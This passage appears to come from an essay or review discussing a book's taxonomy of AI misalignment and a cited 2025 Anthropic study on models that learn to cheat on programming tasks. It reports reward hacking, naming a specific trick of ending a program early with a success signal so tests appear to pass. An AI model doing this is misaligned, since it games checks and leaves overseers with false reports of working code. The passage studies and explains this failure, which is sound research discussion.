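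*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise divides the subject into goal misspecification, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering. The introduction by Brown and Young cites several recent studies in which further training gave language models unexpected and worrying behaviour. One of them, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines what happens after a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. A typical trick was to end a program early with a success signal, so that the tests appeared to pass. Anthropic titled its summary of the study "From shortcuts to sabotage".

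"Shortcut" has its everyday meaning there, a way of getting the reward without doing the work. Such a shortcut works in the training environment and is a fault even without a change of distribution, so it is the same kind of failure as the paused game of Tetris, not the agent that ran past the coin.
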